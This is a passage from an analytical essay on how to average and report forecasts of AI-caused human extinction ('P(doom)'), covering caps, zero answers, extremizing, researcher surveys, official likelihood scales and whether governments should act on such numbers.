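| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 6.2% | 14.4% |

The caps barely change the mean because small probabilities contribute almost nothing to it. The pessimist's 99 percent contributes 19.8 of the mean's 24.8 percentage points, while raising the lowest estimate to 0.1 percent adds only 0.02. On the log-odds scale, the lowest estimate has the most influence because its log-odds are furthest from zero. Raising it to 0.1 percent multiplies the pooled odds by four.

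Geometric means of the probabilities themselves, rather than the odds, have to be rescaled to add up to 100 percent. For these five people, the geometric mean is 0.63 percent for doom and 37.7 percent for survival, which add up to only about 38 percent. Dividing each by the total gives 1.6 percent for doom, the same answer as the geometric mean of odds.

Extra nines at the top of the scale affect the geometric mean of odds as much as extra zeros at the bottom. If the pessimist says 99.999999 percent, the longest figure attributed to Yampolskiy, the mean rises from 24.8 to 25.0 percent and the median doesn't move. The geometric mean of odds rises from 1.6 to 21 percent, even though the nines weren't meant literally. If estimates were capped at 0.1 and 99.9 percent, the result would be 9.6 percent however many nines the pessimist added. Caps distort this kind of average, but they also limit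 the effect of digits that people don't mean.

An analyst with capped data can work out how wrong each average might be. Suppose 40 of 100 forecasters enter the floor of 0.1 percent, but all 40 believe the probability is lower. The median is still correct, because fewer than half the entries are at the floor. The mean is too high by at most 0.04 percentage points (40 percent of 0.1). The error in the geometric mean of odds has no limit. If the 40 believe the probability is one in a million, the pooled odds are about 16 times too high, and if they believe it is one in a billion, about 250 times.

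Metaculus combines its users' forecasts with a *recency-weighted median*, which counts newer forecasts more heavily. The calculation starts from the lowest forecast and adds up the weights until it passes half of the total. Suppose the same five estimates, capped at 0.1–99.9 percent, have weights that rise from 1 for the oldest to 5 for the newest. If the sceptics forecast first and the pessimists last, the weighted median is 20 percent. If they forecast in the opposite order, it is 0.1 percent. With hundreds of forecasters the order matters much less, but a burst of new forecasts from one side can still move the result without anyone changing their mind. Weighting doesn't remove the effect of the floor either, because the site will show 0.1 percent if more than half of the weight is on that value.

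### What to do with an exact zero

A forecast of exactly 0 percent has log-odds of minus infinity, so a single one makes the geometric mean of odds 0 unless another forecast is exactly 100 percent. In that case, the calculation adds infinity to minus infinity, and the mean is undefined.

An analyst who wants to use this method must therefore choose some replacement for zeros. Suppose the most sceptical of the five people had answered 0 instead of one in a million:

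| What the analyst does with the zero | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| Keeps it | 0% |
| Replaces it with one in a quadrillion | 0.026% |
| Replaces it with one in a billion | 0.42% |
| Replaces it with one in a million | 1.6% |
| Replaces it with 0.1% | 6.2% |
| Replaces it with 1% | 9.6% |
| Leaves the person out | 16% |

The replacements in this table produce results between 0.026 and 9.6 percent, and the data give no reason to prefer one over another. The person may think doom is impossible, or may have rounded down from one in 10,000. Leaving the person out is the most drastic choice, though it looks neutral, because it discards an opinion for being too sceptical.

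The choice of replacement value matters less in larger groups. In a group of n people, dividing one replacement value by ten divides the pooled odds by 10^(1/n), which is 1.58 for five people and 1.02 for a hundred. But a large group usually includes more than one forecast of zero. If an analyst pooled the forecasts of all 117 superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT, replacing the seven zeros with one in a quadrillion instead of one in a million would divide the pooled odds by about 3.5. The analyst should at least publish the result for several replacement values. Hadshar's summary avoids the problem by using medians, which stay the same whether a very low answer is 0 or one in a billion.

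The standard deviation of the forecasts' logarithms, a common measure of disagreement, is also undefined if anyone answered 0. Analysts who drop the zeros to calculate it understate the group's disagreement.

Besides deciding how to treat zeros, analysts have to make choices when they summarise researchers' answers to AI Impacts' questions about when AI will reach various milestones. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that they have to fit a curve to each response and then combine the curves, and that both steps take judgement.

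### Errors have more room on one side

A mean can be too moderate even when no individual forecaster has a bias. Suppose the evidence supports a P(doom) of 1 percent, but people judge it imperfectly. Half of them arrive at odds ten times too low and half at odds ten times too high. They will answer 0.1 and 9.2 percent, and the mean is

(0.1 + 9.2) / 2 = 4.6 percent.

The errors are equally large in log-odds, but when the right answer is near 0, estimates have much more room to be too high than too low. If the right answer is 1 percent, an estimate can be up to 99 points too high but at most 1 point too low. Near 100 percent the reverse is true, and if the right answer were 99 percent, the mean would be 95.4 percent. Around 50 percent, estimates have equal room in both directions, and the mean is correct.

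People's estimates of a very low or very high probability typically lean towards 50 percent, so their average does too. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, credit Baron and colleagues with naming this the *end-of-scale effect* in 2014, and point to an earlier analysis by Erev, Wallsten and Budescu.

The geometric mean of odds avoids the error in this example, because +2.30 and −2.30 cancel out and the result is exactly 1 percent. A cap can bring the error back. On a site with a floor of 1 percent, people who believe the probability is 0.1 percent have to enter 1 percent, and the geometric mean of odds rises to 3.1 percent because the floor removes the low errors but leaves the high ones.

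Baron and colleagues also identified a reason for excessive moderation that has nothing to do with the ends of the scale. People who feel that they lack information stay closer to 50 percent. That is reasonable for each of them, but as a group they may have the information that each of them lacks. Suppose five people start from an even chance, and each learns a separate fact that is three times as likely if doom isn't coming. Each of them should answer 25 percent, and all three methods of pooling give 25 percent as well. But someone who knew all five facts would multiply the odds together:

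(1/3)⁵ = 1/243, or 0.41 percent.

### Extremizing

*Extremizing* tries to correct pooled forecasts for both problems by moving them further from 50 percent. The usual formula, which Han and Budescu take from a 1978 paper by Karmarkar, raises the odds to a power γ (gamma):

new odds = (old odds)^γ, or new p = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

This multiplies the forecast's log-odds by γ. A γ of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, a γ above 1 moves it towards 0 or 100 percent, and a γ below 1 moves it towards 50 percent. Forecasts of exactly 0, 50 and 100 percent stay where they are. For the five people with separate facts, a γ of 5 would give the right answer. If they had all learned the same fact, the right γ would be 1, because the group would know no more than any of its members.

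The formula has worked well on geopolitical questions. Mellers and colleagues found that it improved the pooled forecasts of more than 2,000 people in the IARPA tournament, usually with a γ above 1, though in some cases a γ below 1 worked better. Baron and colleagues used the same data and found that experts' forecasts needed less extremizing than other people's, and that medians needed less than means. Turner and colleagues compared several models on a different group from the tournament. The best model adjusted each person's probability first and then averaged the log-odds, which is a point in favour of the geometric mean of odds. Han and Budescu describe all three results.

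Applied to P(doom), the formula can have a huge effect. With a γ of 2.5, the XPT experts' median of 3 percent becomes

(0.03 / 0.97)^2.5 = 0.000168, or about 0.017 percent.

This is about 180 times lower, and below the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent.

Nobody can show that 2.5 is the right exponent for this question, or even that the exponent should be above 1. Forecasters in the IARPA tournament answered hundreds of questions with known outcomes, so researchers could check which exponent would have worked best, but there is no such record for human extinction. Han and Budescu's examples show that the best exponent can vary widely even between two professionals answering the same question. In early 2001, two participants in the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters gave probabilities for that year's inflation. The best exponent was 0.62 for one of them, which cut the error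 score from 0.112 to 0.062, and 3.91 for the other. Han and Budescu could calculate these values only because they knew that inflation was 2.35 percent that year.

The XPT's experts also shared much of what they knew, unlike the five people with separate facts, because they read the same background material and discussed the question in teams before giving their final answers. The 3 percent is a median of experts' estimates, and Baron and colleagues found that expertise and the use of a median each call for less extremizing.

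The formula also takes it for granted that 50 percent is the neutral starting point. For a coin-flip question, such as which of two evenly matched candidates will win, that makes sense. For human extinction it is a strange assumption. Suppose that everyone starts from 1 percent, and that five experts each learn a separate fact that is three times as likely if doom is coming. Each raises their estimate to 2.9 percent. Someone with all five facts would calculate

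odds = (1/99) × 3⁵ = 2.45, or 71 percent.

Extremizing the experts' average with a γ of 2.5 would turn 2.9 percent into 0.016 percent. Although the experts all found reasons to worry, the formula would lower their estimate as if they had found reasons to relax.

A more general version of the formula, the linear log-odds function, can fix this by also multiplying the odds by a constant. With a γ of 2.5 and a constant of 985, forecasts move away from 1 percent instead of 50 percent, and an estimate of 3 percent becomes 14 percent. Without the constant, the same exponent turns it into 0.017 percent. The choice of constant depends on what probability the analyst thinks a reasonable person would assign before hearing any arguments about AI, and people disagree about that almost as much as they do about P(doom).

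Extremizing entries at a floor is especially risky because the formula treats a censored value as if it were strong evidence of safety. With a γ of 2.5, an entry of 0.1 percent becomes one in 32 million.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts collected the answers for the newest round of its survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The mean probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 18.3 percent and the median was 10 percent, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 percent for the same question in the 2023 round.

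The median doubled between the two rounds, while the mean rose by only about an eighth. The researchers may well have become more worried, but the doubling exaggerates how much. Because people like round numbers, a small shift in their answers can move the median a lot. If 49 percent of respondents answer 10 or more and the rest answer 5, the median is 5. If another 2 percent move up to 10, the median becomes 10. In the 2023 round, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how AI Impacts phrased the question. In the newest round, the share was 51 percent across three versions of the question, Portfolio reports.

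The same rounding can make a median very stable when it falls in the middle of a large cluster of identical answers. AI Impacts tested whether unconcerned researchers could have biased the 2023 result by dropping out. In the worst case, the least concerned 5 percent left before the end, and another 5 percent skipped the question. The true medians would then be at what look like the 45th and 47.5th percentiles of the published answers, which are both still 5 percent.

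A fairly small group is responsible for most of the mean. Hanania gives the quartiles of a December 2024 survey, evidently this one, as 1, 10 and 25 percent. So a quarter of respondents answered 1 percent or less, another quarter between 1 and 10, another between 10 and 25, and the rest 25 or more. The mean across all three versions of the question was 18.2 percent, with 1,489 respondents. If the lower three quarters all answered as high as these limits allow, the most worried quarter must average

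4 × 18.2 − (1 + 10 + 25) = 36.8 percent.

If the other researchers all answered as low as possible, the most worried quarter must average 61.8 percent. That quarter accounts for at least half of the mean and perhaps as much as 85 percent.

The least worried quarter of respondents has almost no influence on the mean. AI Impacts suspects that many of the people who answered 0 or 1 percent meant a tiny fraction of a percent, and calls this "irrelevant to the median and nearly irrelevant to the mean". The quartiles support that. If everyone in the lowest quarter had answered 1 percent and meant 0, the mean would be too high by a quarter of a percentage point. But a geometric mean of odds calculated from this survey can't be trusted without knowing what the lowest answers stand for. If that quarter had answered 1 percent and meant one in a million, the pooled odds would be ten times too high.

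The median would be much further off if people who answered 5 or 10 percent also meant something tiny, as the public's answers to FRI's "1 in X" question might suggest. AI Impacts argues that this is unlikely, because somebody who believes one in a million and wants to write a whole number would choose 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave answers above 10 percent, and it would be odd if they all meant a minuscule number, or if the high answers were sincere and only the 5s were not. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social impact of very capable AI gave answers similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who had not, so reflection doesn't seem to lower the estimates. These are good arguments against a large error in the median, though some people who answered 5 percent may not have meant it literally.

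No method of pooling estimates can correct for missing responses. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues, and about 10 percent replied. Its team believes that researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented because these companies now publish less in such venues. The mean across the three versions of the question also combines slightly different events. One version covers only disasters caused by humans' inability to control AI, and another covers only the next hundred years.

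### AI safety leaders and other self-selected groups

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of people who lead work on threats to humanity, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who allowed their answers to be published, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Half of the answers were between 14 and 50 percent, and nine people gave 70 percent or more.

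The lowest answer was 5 percent and the highest was 95, so a cap of 1–99 percent would have changed nothing. The geometric mean of odds is also safe to use here, and the quartiles and range alone put it between about 19 and 50 percent. For the AI researchers, the same calculation would give no lower limit above 0.

| Group | Median | Mean | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 3.2 |
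| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% | 1.8 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 25% | 34.1% | 1.4 |
| Audience at a Harvard event | 40–60% | 50.5% | about 1 |

The last row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which reports the answers an audience at Harvard University gave before the event. Respondents chose from ranges, so the median is a range too. The closer a group's median is to 50 percent, the closer its mean is to its median, as expected if the difference comes mainly from the limited room near 0. Comparisons between groups should therefore use the same average for both. For example, the safety leaders' mean is 3.4 times the researchers' latest median, but the safety leaders' median is only 2.5 times as high.

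The table can't show that people become more worried as they learn more, because those who doubt that AI threatens humanity are unlikely to work on preventing that threat or attend a talk about it. The Harvard question also asked about "unimpeded" AI development, unlike AI Impacts' question. Interviews have the same selection problem. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers a series by the nonprofit Palisade Research in which Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they aren't representative.

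An average can also combine answers to different questions. One of the safety leaders put extinction alone below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which this person thought might not even be bad. Others treated disempowerment as a future in which almost nothing humans value survives. The mean of 34 percent combines these estimates as if they were about the same event.

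### Choosing a method

The median best shows what a typical member of the group thinks. One person can't move it far by exaggerating, and a cap doesn't change it unless the cap affects estimates in the middle of the group. But the median ignores how strongly the minority disagrees. If 49 of 100 experts are certain of doom and the other 51 say one in a million, the median is one in a million.

The medians for separate risks also don't always add up to the median for the total risk. If three people each give a different catastrophe a 9 percent chance and consider the other two impossible, the median for each catastrophe is 0, but the median for the total risk is 9 percent. The XPT's results may contain a mild version of this. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.38 percent for AI, 0.074 percent for nuclear war, 0.012 percent for pathogens and 0.0043 percent for natural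 causes other than disease. These sum to 0.47 percent, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1 percent. Some of them may also have been thinking of other causes or been inconsistent. Means always add up if each forecaster's own numbers do.

The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether the analyst pools the forecasts before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose the five people from the earlier example all learn something that is ten times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. Everyone's odds rise tenfold, and so do the pooled odds, which takes the pooled probability from 1.6 to 14.3 percent. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, the result depends on the order. If each person updates first, the new mean is 41 percent, but if the analyst applies the evidence directly to the old mean of 24.8 percent, the result is 77 percent.

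A defender of the mean can reasonably reply that the evidence should also change how much weight each person gets. If the evidence is more likely when doom is coming, the person who said 99 percent predicted it better than the others and deserves more trust afterwards. Reweighting the five people by how well they predicted the evidence gives the pessimist 61 percent of the weight, and the weighted mean of their new estimates is 77 percent, as before. The inconsistency comes from using the evidence to update the estimates but not the weights.

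The geometric mean of odds makes most sense when forecasters' errors are about equally large in both directions on the log-odds scale, so averaging cancels them out. That may be roughly true of experienced forecasters who have thought about the same question. It is a bad assumption when some answers are zeros, the lowest allowed value or figures of speech, because the method gives the most influence to the numbers people chose least carefully.

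For calculating an expected loss, such as the number of deaths a government should expect, the mean is the natural choice. Suppose a decision-maker thinks that exactly one of the five people has the right probability, but has no idea which. The overall probability of doom is then

(1/5) × 0.0001% + (1/5) × 0.1% + (1/5) × 5% + (1/5) × 20% + (1/5) × 99% = 24.8 percent,

which is the mean. With a world population of 8 billion, that is an expected loss of almost 2 billion lives. Using the median would give 400 million, and the geometric mean of odds about 130 million. The lower figures amount to ignoring most of the possibility that the pessimist is right.

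But the argument depends on those equal weights. If the decision-maker gives the pessimist only a 1 percent chance of being right, and divides the rest equally among the other four, the probability falls to 7.2 percent. Almost all of the sceptics' case against the mean is an objection to giving the pessimist equal weight. They can argue openly for different weights instead of choosing a formula that lowers the answer for reasons unrelated to who is right.

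Good weights are hard to find, but one candidate is how well the XPT's participants predicted each other's answers to the long-range questions, which FRI calls *reciprocal scoring*. Hadshar reports that the best fifth of the AI experts on this measure had a median of 0.24 percent for AI-caused extinction by 2100, compared with 3 percent for all AI experts. The best fifth of the superforecasters had a median of 0.088 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for all superforecasters. Counting only these people would lower both groups' medians, the experts' by a factor of more than twelve.

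The best fifth of the experts is only five people, so its median is one person's answer. It is also unclear whether skill at predicting other people's opinions is related to skill at predicting extinction. Superforecasters did better than experts on this measure because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters would say, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

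## What a floor or ceiling means for reports and decisions

Some forecasters avoid 0 and 100 percent even where a site would accept them. The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended this for any statement that logic alone can't settle. He called it *Cromwell's rule*, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell urged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". For example, Lindley would give the theory that the moon is made of green cheese a small probability, even one in a million, because someone who gave it 0 could not change their mind if astronauts brought back samples of the cheese.

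The reason lies in Bayes' rule, under which people multiply their old odds by the strength of the new evidence. Suppose AI systems seize control of several countries' armies, and suppose this is a million times as likely if doom is coming as if it is not:

| P(doom) before | P(doom) after |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

A million times 0 is still 0, so the coup doesn't change the estimate of the person in the first row. The person in the last row would still have to expect doom even after watching engineers solve every known problem of controlling AI.

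Cromwell's rule excludes only probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, so an estimate of one in a billion satisfies it. The rule is a reason for a forecasting site to reject 0, but not to reject every estimate below 0.1 percent.

### When the reasoning may be wrong

One argument for staying further from the ends concerns mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. A reader who wants the overall probability has to add the chance that the argument has a flaw:

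P(doom) = P(doom if sound) × P(sound) + P(doom if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a model of AI risk gives one in a million, there is a 1 percent chance that the model is flawed, and the risk is 10 percent if it is. Then

P(doom) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001001, or about 0.1 percent.

The result is about 0.1 percent, a thousand times the model's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so it would barely change if the model's figure were one in a billion or zero.

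A 1 percent chance of a flaw is not obviously too high. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors. Slips like these are only one way to go wrong, since an argument also needs an adequate background theory and an adequate model built on it. If each of the three has a 99 percent chance of being good enough, given that the earlier ones are, the whole argument is sound with a probability of only

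0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 97 percent.

These rates are a rough guide at best. Most rounding errors in medical papers don't overturn the conclusion, and nobody has counted the errors in arguments about AI.

Estimates of the danger from particle colliders show how far apart the two terms can be. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Suppose the physics has a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is also one in a million. The total risk is then about 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times the quoted figure.

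The harder number to choose is the risk if the argument fails. For a model that gives one in a million, the total depends on both judgements:

| Chance that the model is flawed | Risk if flawed: 0.01% | Risk if flawed: 1% | Risk if flawed: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00011% | 0.0011% | 0.010% |
| 1% | 0.0002% | 0.010% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 0.0011% | 0.10% | 1.0% |

A sceptic can accept the whole argument and still estimate 0.0002 percent, as long as they think doom would be very unlikely even if their main reason for dismissing it were wrong. To defend that view, they need a second reason that doesn't depend on the first. Ord and colleagues make the same point about independent arguments. If two such arguments each have a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.01 percent. If the risk in that case is 10 percent, the total risk falls from 0.1 percent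 with one argument to about 0.0011 percent with two.

It would be natural to object that extra uncertainty could just as well lower an estimate as raise it. For an estimate in the middle, that is right. But almost any value for the risk if flawed is higher than one in a million, so near 0 the correction goes up. Near 100 percent, it goes down. Take a pessimist whose argument gives 99.9999 percent, with the same 1 percent chance of a flaw and the same 10 percent risk if there is one:

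P(doom) = 0.999999 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 99.1 percent.

The chance of survival rises from one in a million to 0.9 percent, a nine-thousandfold increase. Yampolskiy's "I could be wrong" is a short version of this argument, but anyone who takes it seriously will find it hard to justify a probability of doom like 99.9999 percent.

The correction applies to the output of a model or a chain of reasoning. Many people who give a P(doom) have no model and report an overall judgement, which may already allow for their own mistakes. If it does, adding another 0.1 percentage points would count the same doubt twice. Before making the correction, a reader should find out whether the number is the output of a model or argument, or an overall judgement.

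### Why there is no universal floor

It is tempting to conclude that nobody should ever go below 0.1 percent. But probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100 percent. Suppose someone divides the next 38 years into 2,000 weeks and asks, for each week, how likely it is that AI will destroy humanity in that particular week. Humanity can be destroyed only once, and a floor of 0.1 percent would give

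2,000 × 0.1 percent = 200 percent.

If 2,000 weeks are treated as mutually exclusive outcomes, their probabilities can average at most 0.05 percent. A forecaster must therefore give most weeks a probability below the floor, however unsure they are of their reasoning.

The argument about flawed models still holds despite this objection, because the risk if the reasoning is flawed is smaller for a narrower question. Suppose that doom has a 10 percent chance over the whole period if the sceptic's reasoning is flawed. Its chance in any one week is then about 0.005 percent. Multiplying that by the 1 percent chance of a flaw gives 0.00005 percent per week, which again adds up to 0.1 percent over the 2,000 weeks. So a person can have good reason not to go below 0.1 percent for doom in general, and equally good reason to go far below it for doom in a given week or by a given method. A site's cap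 doesn't reflect that difference, so it isn't a guide to how confident anyone should be.

### Eight million deaths or eight thousand

Whether a floor affects a decision depends on how people use the estimate. With a world population of 8 billion, a 0.1 percent chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000. If a sceptic believes the chance is one in a million but enters 0.1 percent because the site accepts nothing lower, an analyst who takes the entry literally will overestimate expected deaths by a factor of a thousand.

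Suppose a government is considering a measure that would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth, whatever that risk is, and is willing to pay up to $5 million for each expected death it prevents. The cost per expected life saved is:

| Cost of the measure | If P(doom) is one in a million | If P(doom) is 0.1% | If P(doom) is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1.25 million | $1,250 | $12.50 |
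| $10 billion | $12.5 million | $12,500 | $125 |
| $10 trillion | $12.5 billion | $12.5 million | $125,000 |

The $1 billion measure is worth buying at all three probabilities, so the government doesn't need to know which is right. The $10 billion measure is worth it at 0.1 percent but not at one in a million. The $10 trillion measure is worth it only at 10 percent. In general, the most that the government should pay is

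P(doom) × 0.1 × 8 billion × $5 million,

which is $4 billion at one in a million and $4 trillion at 0.1 percent. An analyst who mistakes the floor for the sceptic's belief will give the wrong advice about every measure that costs between those two amounts, and the right advice about cheaper and dearer ones. (The calculation counts only people alive today and assumes that the measure does no harm of its own.)

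The floor also matters when a government ranks threats. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large asteroid impact, or roughly 1 in 14 million by 2100. Someone who puts AI doom at 1 in a million by then considers it about 14 times as likely as the impact. On a site with a floor of 0.1 percent, they would have to enter 0.1 percent for both, so the two threats would appear to deserve equal attention.

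Estimates of 99.9 and 99.9999 percent give almost the same expected number of deaths, 7.992 billion and 7.999992 billion, but the chance of survival falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. An international ban with a 10 percent chance of preventing superintelligence altogether might cut the probability of doom by a tenth, which would save about 800 million expected lives under either estimate. If safety research made survival ten times as likely by improving a very small chance of control, it would save 72 million expected lives at 99.9 percent, but only 72,000 at 99.9999 percent. Two pessimists who agree about the ban could therefore disagree about whether the research is worth funding, and capping their estimates at 99.9 percent would hide the reason.

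On some views, extinction can also be so bad that its probability doesn't matter. If the loss is infinite, a 0.1 percent chance and a one-in-a-million chance of it both give an infinite expected loss, so the floor doesn't change the expected loss. Philosophers call a related problem *Pascal's mugging*, in which someone can justify any demand by promising or threatening a large enough outcome, however unlikely their story is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* disaster, replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are very far from tiny. That reply is fair when the estimate is 5 or 10 percent, but it doesn't work for a group of forecasts at the floor, because a reader can't tell which of them stand for tiny probabilities.

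### Official likelihood scales

Governments and scientific bodies had to decide how to report extreme probabilities long before anyone asked for a P(doom). They adopted scales that use words or numbered bands instead of exact figures.

| Scale | Lowest band | Highest band | Where one in a million falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence (ICD 203) | 1–5%, "almost no chance" or "remote" | 95–99%, "almost certain" or "nearly certain" | Below the scale |
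| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 0–1%, "exceptionally unlikely" | 99–100%, "virtually certain" | Lowest band |
| UK National Risk Register | Below 0.2% | Above 25% | Lowest band |

The American scale comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Analysts who express a likelihood have to use one of the directive's seven bands, which cover only 1 to 99 percent. An analyst who believed the probability was one in a million would probably write "remote", and a reader who looked up the word would find a probability of at least 1 percent, which is 10,000 times higher.

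The IPCC's scale reaches 0 and 100 percent, but everything below 1 percent shares one label. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, call the boundaries between labels "fuzzy" and prefer a range or a full probability distribution when there is enough information for one. They also encourage authors to report on the tails of the distribution, because unlikely outcomes can matter a great deal if they are large or irreversible. They allow authors to state a finding as fact where the evidence is overwhelming, which goes further than Lindley would.

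Both organisations separate how likely something is from how good the evidence is. Mastrandrea and colleagues have a second scale for confidence, from "very low" to "very high", and tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". ODNI forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two. A bare P(doom) gives only the likelihood, so a figure of 1 percent looks the same whether it comes from months of work or a quick guess. A second scale does not solve every problem, though. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three later IPCC reports, notes criticism that authors had applied the framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remained unclear.

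The British register distinguishes most finely among small probabilities. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists five likelihood bands: below 0.2 percent, 0.2–1, 1–5, 5–25 and above 25 percent. The upper limit of each middle band is five times its lower limit, so the scale is roughly logarithmic. It has little detail above 25 percent because, as The Record reports, the register treats all its risks as relatively unlikely.

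A P(doom) for 2100 doesn't fit directly on this scale, because the register covers the next five years, or the next two for malicious acts such as cyberattacks. If the risk is spread evenly over time, the XPT experts' 3 percent by 2100 becomes 0.19 percent in five years, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent becomes 0.02 percent. Both fall in the lowest band, so the eightfold difference between the groups disappears. The AI safety leaders' median of 25 percent becomes about 1.7 percent, which falls two bands higher. Many of these people expect the danger to grow, so their actual figures for the next five years would be lower.

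The register has no entry for AI doom. It covers sudden events and uses a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes. The British government treats AI as a *chronic risk*, a long-term challenge that it assesses by another method. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks. In a parliamentary answer, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) said that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes scenarios where humans lose control of AI.

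An earlier UK government paper on frontier AI addressed existential risk in words rather than numbers. It said there was not enough evidence to rule the threat out, but that "many experts see this as highly unlikely". According to The Record, British intelligence analysts use "highly unlikely" to mean 5 to 25 percent. Readers cannot tell whether the paper used the phrase in that sense. The phrase could equally well describe the estimates of the XPT superforecasters or those of the AI safety leaders.

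### Should governments use these numbers?

The calculations above assume that a P(doom) is informative enough to use, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept such forecasts as an academic exercise and object only to governments acting on them. They argue that a state owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, for example by limiting the release of open AI models, and that an unjustified estimate has no authority.

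They see three ways a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is much like extinction by AI. The second is to combine observations with theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones that nobody has seen, but AI risk depends on future technology and politics, for which there is no comparable theory. The third is personal judgement, but judgements differ enormously. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to see on the tournament's graph.

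A good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. Forecaster F always reports it, while Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1 percent. F is better by construction, but if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, it would take on the order of a hundred million questions to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference with log scores, and a trillion with Brier scores. They conclude that systematic overestimation of small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

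That conclusion is too strong. F and G answer different sets of questions in this example, so the luck of the draw drowns out a very small difference in skill. Suppose instead that they answer the same questions, and that every question has a true probability below 1 percent. F's average advantage in log score is then about 0.0025 per question, with a variance of about 0.0025, and the number of questions needed for 95 percent confidence is roughly

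1.645² × 0.0025 / 0.0025² ≈ 1,100.

An organiser could run a tournament of 1,100 questions about unlikely events, though it would be large and unusual. The more basic objection is that such a tournament wouldn't show that skill at estimating small risks in general carries over to AI extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it and because the log score penalizes underestimates far more than overestimates. They argue that a forecaster who is torn between several values should therefore report one near the top of the range. Their note specifies that reporting the mean of those values gives the best expected score under a proper scoring rule. Someone who gives equal weight to 1 percent and one in a million should therefore enter about 0.5 percent. That figure may not describe what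 the person "really" thinks, but it is the right one for calculating an expected loss, so it is odd to treat it as inflated in an argument about policy.

At a 1 percent probability of doom, the expected loss is 80 million lives, and at 0.01 percent it is 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that governments will take the higher figure as grounds for drastic steps such as stopping AI development. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. That would rule out any policy whose value depends on one column of the table above being right.

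A commenter replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase it. The commenter added that if a good policy has to help when the risk is negligible, perhaps it should also have to help when the risk is high. This seems right. Rejecting all the estimates removes one argument for restrictions, but it can't by itself show that having no restrictions is safer. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that decision-makers in other fields also have to work with rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is one of the options and has risks too.

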